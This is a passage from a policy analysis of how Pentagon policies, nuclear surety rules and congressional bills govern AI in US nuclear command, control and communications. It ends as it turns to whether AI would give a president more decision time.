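The spending visible in budget documents is small. One Air Force research budget line pays for STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center to develop tools that monitor the condition of the NC3 system and the risks to it as adversaries learn to disrupt it. The Pentagon requested $20.9 million for the line in fiscal year 2024 and $19.6 million in 2025, according to HigherGov's *Command, Control, Communication, and Computers (C4)*, which summarises federal budget documents. These figures cover the whole line, and AI could account for only a fraction of it. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that all of NC3 will cost $154 billion over ten years, or about $15.4 billion a year. The 2025 request is roughly an eighth of one per cent of that annual figure.

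Congress has added its own funding. According to HigherGov, one addition, the NC3 Network Sensor Demonstration, supports the deployment of cyber instrumentation pilots, network sensors and analytics. Another pays for REACH, a facility where STRATCOM, the Navy, the Air Force and intelligence agencies can model the NC3 system and test prototypes. Together with Cotton's testimony, the sensor money shows that the cyber pilot is funded, but not how much of the analysis uses machine learning.

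STRATCOM's requirements documents for the next NC3 system would have more detail, but Cotton gave the Senate only their general themes. If a requirement said that a network must "adapt" to damage, for instance, one contractor could offer written rules and another machine learning. The choice might appear only in a classified design, long after senators had approved the funding.

Secrecy probably makes the public record unrepresentative as well as incomplete. The Air Force had to describe the Minuteman data tool openly because it wanted ideas from companies, and much of the data was unclassified. It would have no such reason to publicise software that assesses an attack or drafts strike options. Maintenance may therefore look like the main part of the military's nuclear AI work only because it is the easiest part to publish. It would also be a mistake to assume that a classified programme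 uses AI, since it may contain none.

In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) criticise the United States and China for being opaque about AI's role in NC3, which they blame on competition between the two countries. Some of the secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew which traffic patterns triggered an intrusion alert could avoid them, and one who knew how the router rated its links could make it drop good ones. But the public also doesn't know whether software can disconnect a site without human approval, or whether a planner must check every option the software drafts, and an enemy would gain much less from learning these things.

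Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, said there was no standing Pentagon guidance "as far as we can tell" on whether and how to integrate AI into NC3 (Hirsh 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Cotton had said the previous November that he had written a document on what STRATCOM should and should not do with AI. Both accounts can be true, because his rules would not bind the Air Force office that builds a router or the Navy office that buys a submarine's radio.

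## How Pentagon AI policies apply to nuclear command

The Pentagon has published no policy specifically on AI in nuclear command. Several general policies would apply to an AI tool in NC3, but the best known, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, would not cover most of the tools officials have described. The department's AI ethical principles would cover all of them, though compliance is uneven. The nuclear safety rules are much stricter, but they focus more on accidental and unauthorised launches than on bad advice. Since January 2026 the department has been under orders to adopt AI faster, with no public exemption for nuclear systems.

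### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department reissued it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, described the reissue in *Noteworthy* as the directive's first major update.

President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force in December 2026.

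The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft rather than enemy aircraft in general.

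Both kinds of system must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define the appropriate level, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. Some flexibility makes sense, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets must fire faster than a person can approve each shot. But the phrase sets no minimum level of human judgment for nuclear weapons and doesn't require a human in the loop.

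Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a weapon before formal development. They must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will stop or consult an operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles do not need this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

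The directive's main text does not mention nuclear weapons, so it gives them no exemption or special treatment. A Minuteman missile is semi-autonomous at most, because people choose its target.

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automated system that would use responses a president had approved in advance. This system is harder to classify, although it sounds like an autonomous weapon. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, provided that an operator selects the targets. If the approved responses named particular silos and bases, a lawyer could argue that the system was semi-autonomous and needed no senior review.

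The argument is weak, because the software would choose between sets of targets, and a president who signed a list years earlier is hardly the weapon's operator. Even on the stricter reading, the directive would only require senior officials' approval for the system, whereas the 2022 human-control pledge rules it out.

### Whether the directive covers decision support

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," such as software that summarises intelligence or predicts when a radio will fail. It also excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities, which appear to include the network defences that Davis described to the Senate.

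The directive could arguably cover more of NC3. The Pentagon's definition of a weapon system includes the equipment that supports a weapon, and the Air Force manages its own part of NC3 as a weapon system. The directive also states that a semi-autonomous weapon may use software to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank them by priority. A program that ranked targets inside a launch system could therefore fall under the directive, but a separate program that told a general what the radars had detected almost certainly would not, because it would neither select a target nor help a weapon hit one.

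CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader definition that would treat the software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right, including software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update. The CSIS definition would probably cover a tool that drafts strike options, but it might not cover missile-warning software, whose output goes into a briefing and need not include any targets. Anyone who wants the rewritten directive to protect the information given to the president would have to ask for that explicitly.

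### The ethical principles and responsible-AI guidance

The AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, have no such exclusion. They apply to the department's AI capabilities in general, including those used in maintenance forecasting and in missiles.

The Pentagon has five ethical principles for AI. People must use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for AI ("responsible"), and the department must try to minimise unintended bias ("equitable"). Staff must understand the technology well enough to use it, and others must be able to audit its methods and data sources ("traceable"). Each capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for those uses throughout its life ("reliable"). People must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off ("governable").

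The requirement for well-defined uses constrains AI in nuclear command. STRATCOM could define and test a tool that condenses satellite reports into four lines. It would be much harder to test a chatbot that officers could ask anything, from the range of a missile to whether an enemy leader was bluffing. Being able to switch a tool off is also of little use unless the crew can still do the work without it.

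The department turned the principles into a programme it calls Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the programme. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan listed 64 tasks to put the tenets into practice. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sets the guidance, and the services, commands and agencies carry it out.

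The tenets' weakness is enforcement. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are "a memo" and not a department instruction. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of officials from 10 AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the product continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 is a small sample given that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

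The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help, had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). According to NPR's account of the GAO report, the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

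The principles seem to remain in place. In October, GAO still described them as the basis of Responsible AI. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy redefined that term and required officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with it.

### Nuclear surety and certification

The Pentagon uses the term "nuclear surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under proper control. Its main public policy on the subject, Directive 3150.02, has four standards, which long predate language models. They require measures to prevent a weapon involved in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion, prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without authority, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep weapons physically secure.

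The standard on inadvertent launch applies in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones, such as a fire or a power surge. An analyst can trace every path to a launch signal in a program made of written rules, but nobody can do that reliably with a large neural network. The simplest way to meet the standard is to keep the network physically separate from anything that can arm or launch a weapon. The surety rules therefore come close to banning machine learning from launch equipment, though they don't mention AI.

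The four standards offer much less protection against a mistaken briefing. If a false summary leads a president to believe that an attack is under way, a launch order that follows is still valid and comes from the proper authority. The crew can authenticate it and launch without breaching any of the standards.

The same is true of the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present for sensitive tasks, each able to spot a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. Software doesn't count as one of the two. But if both officers have read the same faulty summary, neither is well placed to correct the errors the other took from it, even if they follow every procedure.

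The Air Force also certifies equipment and software before crews may use them with nuclear weapons, and it reviews later changes to certified items. For the most critical software, a group independent of the developer also looks for ways the program could contribute to an unauthorised or accidental launch. Other NC3 systems are meant to comply with STRATCOM's engineering standards. Much of the detail of these requirements is secret.

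Whether a tool faces a long review probably depends on where it runs. Software on a certified launch console would need one before anyone could install it or change any of its code. The same software on an ordinary classified computer might involve no certified equipment and so avoid that review, even if the officer relied on it just as heavily.

### What the 2026 strategy changed

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda from that day. Hegseth addressed the strategy to the combatant commanders, so it applies to STRATCOM. Each command had 30 days to choose at least three AI projects to speed up and to appoint an official to lead AI integration.

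The public text does not mention or exempt nuclear weapons, but a classified annex could do either. Two of its seven leading projects may be relevant. Agent Network will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Project Grant is supposed to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results." That could mean software for judging how rivals respond to American moves, including nuclear ones, but the wording is too vague to tell.

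The strategy requires the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. STRATCOM could presumably keep an older model on a warning terminal, since the requirement concerns the ability to update. But Hegseth also wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old."

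Nuclear certification, by contrast, depends on knowing exactly which version is in service. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, so testers would have to run 100 a day to finish in 30 days. A computer could do that easily if it checked only the text. It would be far harder to have an officer read each summary and decide what to do, which is the most important part of the test.

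Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers." A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat such barriers as operational risks. Directive 3000.09, the ethical principles and Directive 3150.02 are department policy, so the strategy, read literally, would let the board waive any of them for an AI project, except where a statute requires the same thing.

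The board seems unlikely to waive a rule against accidental nuclear launch, and there is no public sign that it has tried. It seems more likely to waive a test of summarising software. The board belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job includes clearing obstacles to AI. Since August 2025, the same official has also supervised the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees responsible AI.

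Independent testers also have limited capacity. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the Pentagon's operational testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route for buying weapons. The figure covers all kinds of weapons, and most NC3 software may come through other routes.

Hegseth justified this approach by arguing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment." In a conventional war he may often be right, since a drone that arrives a year late cannot help the troops who needed it. His argument also has some merit for NC3 network defence, where attackers are improving their tools as well. It is much less convincing for advice to a president, because STRATCOM can already brief a president without a language model. Another year of testing would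 therefore do little harm, while an error could be impossible to correct.

Trump's June memorandum is more cautious about testing, and calls for "rigorous" testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also makes commanders accountable for lawful use and orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes military command and control. That policy and another classified annex were due by 3 September. If the policy sets real requirements, it will matter more to NC3 software than the weapons directive does.

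The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons either. It rescinded Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance," which almost certainly includes the 2024 framework. The general AI rules therefore lost their one explicit nuclear ban.

The department also has new guidance on using AI to write software, which took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). AI could influence NC3 this way even if the finished program contained no AI, for example if a coding model wrote part of a message router. The old nuclear rules work fairly well in this case, because reviewers can read and test the finished code whoever wrote it.

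### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies usually forbid some uses of their models, and the January strategy aimed to remove such limits from military contracts. It gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the journal called "unprecedented coercive actions." Neither safeguard was specifically about nuclear command. The weapons safeguard would presumably cover an automated launch system, but neither would cover a tool that summarised warning data.

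The Pentagon announced agreements with eight other leading AI companies in May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The June memorandum directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advised companies to expect the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

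The Pentagon has a good case for control over software in NC3. A company's filter that blocked any discussion of nuclear attack could stop a tool from summarising a missile warning. A company could also change the model overnight, and the new version might omit reports it classified as doubtful. The June memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Even people who want no AI in nuclear command should welcome that rule for any tool that is used there.

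A contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the limits entirely to the government. The 2022 human-control pledge is a policy, so breaking it would not necessarily be unlawful, and a company could not rely on it to refuse a use the contract allowed. A company's limits can also provide technical information about its model. If the developer says that its model is unfit for identifying missiles, STRATCOM should want to know why. The contract could leave out the company's prohibition on that use and still require the company to share its test results.

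### One summary tool under each rule

Suppose STRATCOM wants a language model that reads satellite, radar and intelligence reports and writes a four-line summary for a watch officer. The officer can open the original reports, and the tool cannot send messages or connect to any weapon.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What it would require | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Almost certainly not, because the tool is not a weapon system | Nothing | Nobody |
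| AI ethical principles | Yes | A defined use, testing, auditable sources and a way to switch it off | No single named official |
| Responsible-AI guidance | Yes, as guidance | Oversight, verification and monitoring | No single named official |
| Nuclear surety standards | Probably not, while the tool is separate from weapons | Nothing beyond that separation | Nuclear safety officials, if it connects to a weapon system |
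| NC3 standards and certification | Probably, if it runs on NC3 equipment | Review of the software and of later changes | The service that supplies it, under STRATCOM's standards |
| January 2026 strategy | Yes | Rapid model updates and "any lawful use" terms | The board can waive rules that are not in a statute |
| June 2026 memorandum | Yes | Rigorous testing and no unapproved changes by the company | Depends on the policies it ordered |
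| 2022 human-control pledge | Yes, if the summary is critical to informing the president | A person who must act before the information goes further | No official named |

The tool would also need an authorisation to operate, the standard approval for connecting software to a military network. An official signs it after considering the security risks. This is the only approval the tool would certainly need, and it mainly addresses whether an intruder could get in or data could leak out, so it would not establish that the summaries were accurate. The January strategy calls for parts of the department to accept one another's authorisations more quickly, so a model that one command approved for office work could reach another command with little further review.

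A satellite could report a launch and an intelligence centre could repeat the alert in its own message. If the model then wrote that two sources had reported a missile, the officer might take them to be independent and tell the warning conference that an attack was much more likely, although no radar had detected anything. The model's simple mistake about where a report came from would undermine the main protection against a false alarm.

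The principle of traceability should prevent a model from treating repeated reports as independent. A programme office that took the principle seriously would label every statement with its original sensor, then plant repeated reports in a test and count how often the model made this mistake. But the principle does not require that test or set an acceptable number of errors, so a less careful office could claim to have complied by showing that the model's summaries were accurate on average.

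Small changes to the tool would change how the policies apply. If it sent critical alerts by itself while the officer only supervised, it would breach the pledge. If it recommended targets and passed them to a weapon, Directive 3000.09 might apply. If the company released a better model, a tool on certified equipment would need another review to use it, while one on an uncertified computer might switch within the month.

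### Whether the nuclear rules fill the gaps

No official has to certify that an advisory tool is accurate enough for its role in a nuclear decision. These policies also do not specify which jobs in NC3 are closed to AI. Shanahan recommended that staff tell a commander when a language model wrote part of an assessment, but the policies do not require this. Wolfsthal's remark that there was no standing guidance on AI in NC3 still seems right, at least based on what is public.

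A nuclear officer could argue that the gaps matter less than they appear to. NC3 already has some of the strictest controls in the military, and its managers are slow to change anything. Warning staff still compare sensors and confirm reports by voice, regardless of any summary they receive, and crews train and take tests constantly. Rules that don't mention AI also avoid disputes over what counts as AI, as the 2022 pledge does. A special AI policy might even weaken the existing rules if a programme office treated a completed AI checklist as a substitute for nuclear certification.

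This reply is persuasive for consoles, codes and the equipment that carries orders, where the existing rules would keep out most machine learning without a new directive. It is less persuasive for warning, because the two-sensor rule works only if staff can tell which sensor produced which report, and a summary can hide that. It is weakest for tools outside NC3. The January strategy gave three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models at every level of classification. This is the indirect route that worried Shanahan, and nuclear certification was never meant to cover ordinary intelligence work.

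STRATCOM could close part of the gap without a new national policy. Its commander could require a named officer to approve each AI tool that supplies information to a warning or planning desk, including tools on ordinary computers, and to approve every change of model. The rule would apply only to STRATCOM's staff, and Cotton's unpublished document on the use of AI may already contain a similar rule.

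## What Congress has required

Human control of nuclear weapons rests mainly on policy rather than law. Congress made its clearest enacted statement on AI and nuclear weapons in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, but it does not prohibit any use of AI. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a prohibition, which does not appear to have become law by early December. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not cover the use of AI to produce the warnings, summaries and draft options that lead a president to that decision.

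### The 2023 bill

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Buck was a Republican and the others were Democrats. Their bill would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapon system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control.

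A spending ban is one of the stronger tools Congress has, because officials who ignore it risk more than the reprimand they might get for departing from policy. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who spend money that Congress has withheld can lose their jobs, and those who do it knowingly can be prosecuted.

But the bill applied only to autonomous weapon systems. It would not have covered software that alerts a president to an attack under way, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover either. The bill expired without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025.

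### The 2025 policy statement

The provision that passed, section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act, is weaker. It sets a US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," whether by affecting how the weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions.

For example, a missile that launched automatically on receiving a valid order, with no crew to turn the keys, would violate that principle. Message-routing software that let a forged order through would compromise validation.

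All three concern the weapons or the order, and none clearly covers a mistaken missile warning, which does its damage before there is an order to validate. The 2022 human-control pledge is broader than the law here because it also covers informing the president. A lawyer could argue that the rule requiring two independent sensors is also a nuclear safeguard, but the list offers little support for that argument.

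The provision would also be very hard to enforce. It uses "should," withholds no money, requires no report and makes no official responsible for compliance. Courts rarely treat a statement of policy as creating a duty, and it is hard to see who could sue over secret software in a warning centre. The provision's value is mostly political, because a senator can ask a STRATCOM commander how a new system complies with it, and a president who disliked it would need Congress to repeal it.

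### What the 2026 act added

The fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The provisions it examines closely are not specific to nuclear weapons, but some could apply to nuclear command.

Section 1535 orders the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. By 31 January 2027 the committee must give Congress a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. It must also analyse how such systems would affect operational commands, which include STRATCOM, and propose guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making.

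The committee could use that mandate to say which jobs in NC3 AI should not do, but it does not have to mention nuclear weapons. It must meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due, and it has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the Pentagon had met the 1 April deadline for setting it up, although the act does not require an announcement. In a March letter, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the plans and suggested that the committee look at competition with China. A similar letter about nuclear command might do more than the wording of the act to get the committee to address the subject, because the committee will exist until the end of 2027 and is not required to produce anything after January.

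Section 1533 creates a team, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models. The method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the ethical principles, and the depth of each assessment must depend on the risk of the model's final use. A model that summarises missile warnings should therefore get a much closer assessment than one that drafts travel forms.

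The warning tool might not be assessed, however, because the act requires assessments only of "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year in the department. A tool that 60 watch officers used to summarise satellite and radar reports would fall below the threshold, while a personnel chatbot with 10,000 users would far exceed it. Basumallik and colleagues argue more generally that some of the most consequential systems may have few users. If the warning tool ran on a popular commercial model, assessors would presumably examine that model, but not necessarily its use for warning.

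The schedule is also slow. The method is due in June 2027, and the first round of assessments is due by January 2028. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy sets a 30-day deployment target, so many models could enter and leave service before anyone had to assess them by the new method.

Congress has also required more reporting on autonomous weapons. Under section 1061, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and explain why, for which system and for how long. Earlier acts require annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, which would include the rewrite President Trump ordered in June. These requirements would alert Congress if the Pentagon used a waiver to rush an autonomous nuclear weapon into service, but not if it adopted a new tool for briefing the president, which needs no waiver.

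### The Senate's proposed ban

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 act by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to Arms Control Today, the text categorically prohibits the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon."

Most of the AI language came from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Kelly with the provision that keeps humans in authority over lethal force.

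The ban would clearly rule out the automated response that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, because software would decide to launch on the day of an attack, even if a president had approved the responses in advance. The word "detonation" extends the ban to software that decides whether to detonate a weapon that people have already launched.

The ban probably would not cover Herbert Lin's case of software that gives the president a confident recommendation, because the president would still make the decision. Reading AI used "for" a decision to include AI that advises on it would forbid almost any AI in a nuclear briefing, and the committee gave no sign of intending that. Arms Control Today notes that the text does not even ban AI from nuclear targeting.

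The Senate's word "initiate" is narrower than the 2022 pledge, which also covers decisions to end nuclear use. Under the Senate wording, software could apparently call off a strike by itself.

The bill's general rules on AI might do more to improve advice. They would require human supervision, a means of stopping a system, fail-safes for manual control and records of the data and logic behind target selection. If software helped to draft a nuclear option, a planner could use these records to see why it had left out a base. The bill would also create a repository for failures and near misses. If a watch officer caught a summary that had counted one satellite report twice, other commands using the same model could learn of the mistake from the repository.

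It is uncertain how far these rules would apply to NC3, because the standard they elaborate concerns human judgement over the use of force. A warning summary does not itself use force, but it could lead to the use of force on a large scale. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking performance, though the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

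The same bill strongly promotes AI elsewhere. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes a department-wide "ecosystem" for deploying AI agents at scale and speed, and security standards for them. If agents spread through intelligence and planning offices, they could shape nuclear advice in the indirect way Shanahan described without breaking the ban on AI launch decisions.

### The House version and the bill's status

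Representatives Mike Rogers, a Republican, and Adam Smith, a Democrat, introduced the House bill. Its AI provisions leave much more to the Pentagon. They would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force," as Basumallik and colleagues quote the bill, and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use. Neither Basumallik and colleagues nor Arms Control Today report a nuclear prohibition in the House text.

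In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the part from the subcommittee responsible for nuclear forces lists no item on AI in nuclear command. It would require the report on plans for nuclear weapons and their command system every four years instead of every two. That is a long time for Congress to wait for a regular account of NC3 when AI models change every few months.

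The subcommittee asked for two briefings that relate to NC3. One concerns satellite terminals for missile defence that would use AI to combine sensor data. The other concerns multiple satellite paths for "no-fail missions," including NC3 aircraft. Members could use either briefing to ask whether the same software would be used for nuclear warning, or whether AI would choose the path for a president's order.

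The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In the Senate, a motion to move towards debate got 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Democrats blocked it because of the war with Iran, not because of AI (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026).

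Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* that Democrats were still trying in mid-November to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel. The nuclear ban therefore remained a proposal in early December, as far as the public record shows. Negotiators could keep it, turn it into another policy statement or drop it. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the ban will expire, as the 2023 bill did.

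### The launch decision or the information behind it

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the broadest rules. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to launch or detonate them. She introduced it on 2 June, but the committee left the targeting ban out of the NDAA.

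The targeting ban would restrict more of Cotton's plans than the Senate committee's text does. Planners could no longer ask a model which bases to strike. They could probably still use software to work out which bombers were available. It is less clear whether they could use a program that matched weapons to a list of targets and recommended removing some targets, or an image model that found a missile launcher which a planner later chose to target. "Execution" is also ambiguous, because it might include software that picks a route for the president's order. Network defence would remain legal because the bill expressly protects AI used for cyber security.

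Gillibrand's bill also comes closest to regulating the advice. It defines "high-consequence" applications to include any use relating to NC3. Before the Pentagon deployed such an application, an official at the level of under secretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and had documented failure modes, fallback procedures and usable logs. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. The people responsible for the application would need training in its limits, the power to override it and, where technically feasible, enough information to understand its important outputs.

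This would require a senior official to approve the tool that summarises missile warnings for that specific use, which the Pentagon's policies do not. But although the definition mentions NC3, the only NC3 uses on the list of categories that the secretary must designate are target selection and launch, which the bill bans anyway. A secretary who wanted to avoid the extra review could therefore argue that warning software needed no designation.

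| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it does | Does it reach the information behind a decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 bill | Expired | Bars money for autonomous launch or targeting without meaningful human control | No |
| Fiscal 2025 act | Law | States a policy on weapons, orders and human execution | Not clearly |
| Fiscal 2026 act | Law | Requires a steering committee and model assessments | Perhaps, but small systems can escape assessment |
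| Senate's fiscal 2027 bill | Apparently not law | Bars AI from the decision to initiate a launch or detonation | Not through the ban; perhaps through its general AI rules |
| House's fiscal 2027 bill | Passed by the House | Requires a new policy that preserves command responsibility | Not specifically |
| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced, not law | Bars AI from targeting and launch; requires approval of high-consequence uses | Yes, if the secretary designates the use |

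### Whether human control should be law

The best argument for a statute is that neither a new administration nor Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could set it aside on its own. An administration can change a policy quickly and without asking anyone, which is how the 2024 framework's ban on automated nuclear use has already lost its backing. The board can waive requirements that are not in a statute.

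If Congress banned automated launch decisions, a supplier could decline such work without breaching an "any lawful use" contract. The 2022 pledge alone does not allow this. Foreign governments might also find a law more reassuring than a pledge, though they still could not verify compliance.

The Senate's ban stops only a machine from deciding on a nuclear launch and leaves the president free to order one. The objection that Congress should not dictate how a president acts as commander in chief in a nuclear war is therefore weak against it. Congress also controls military spending and regularly legislates on nuclear forces. U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the same defence bill, also prohibits reducing the number of intercontinental ballistic missiles. The objection is stronger against a rule on advice, since a president might reasonably want to see a forecast or a target list that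 Congress had forbidden the staff to produce with AI.

Rigidity is a more serious problem. Gillibrand's bill uses a definition of AI from a 2020 law that covers machine-based systems which make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Ordinary planning software with no machine learning might fit that definition, so a ban on AI targeting could force STRATCOM to give up tools it already trusts. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules Congress writes on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years unless lawmakers renew them. That would suit testing standards, which will soon be outdated, much better than a ban on automated launch, because the reason for having a person decide does not depend on how good current models are.

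The last objection is that a ban would change almost nothing, since no serving official has publicly proposed letting AI decide on a launch. That is true, and it also means a ban would have few drawbacks. The danger is that lawmakers might think they had dealt with AI in nuclear command, while the plans officials have described, for sorting warnings and drafting options, could still go ahead. Congress could cover some of those plans with a small amendment to section 1533 that requires an assessment of any model serving a nuclear warning or planning desk, however few people use it.

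## Would AI give a president more time and better information?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command often say that faster analysis would widen a leader's "decision space", meaning the time to decide and the range of choices. Critics expect AI to speed up crises and make wrong information more convincing. AI does save staff time, but it would give a president little extra time while missiles were in the air. It is more likely to improve the president's information, as long as people can still check a warning against sensor data that the same software has not processed.

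### Whose time AI would save

Leaders in a nuclear crisis have little time to decide and are under high stress. AI that gave them more time could therefore greatly reduce the risk of a war neither side intended, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

The clearest evidence that AI saves time comes from conventional targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. But US forces used much of that speed to attack thousands of targets in a short period, so commanders did not necessarily get more time to think about each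 one.

In a missile attack, AI would give a president more time only if it shortened the step that was delaying the briefing. Suppose, for illustration, that staff take a minute to process the satellite data, a radar detects the missiles eight minutes after launch, and the briefing starts at minute ten. Software that processed the satellite data in ten seconds would save the staff 50 seconds, but the radar would still detect the missiles at minute eight, because they would not rise above its horizon any sooner. The president would gain no time unless the staff began the briefing from the satellite data alone.

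If software drafted the briefing while everyone waited for the radar, the briefing might start at minute nine. An extra minute matters when the president has fewer than ten, but AI cannot wake the president or get the secretary of defense to a telephone. A president who had decided beforehand not to launch until a nuclear weapon had exploded would gain far more time than any software could provide.

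The gain could be much larger in a slow crisis, where Cotton's hope of answering a president's request in minutes instead of hours makes the most sense.

### Whether rivals would cancel the gain

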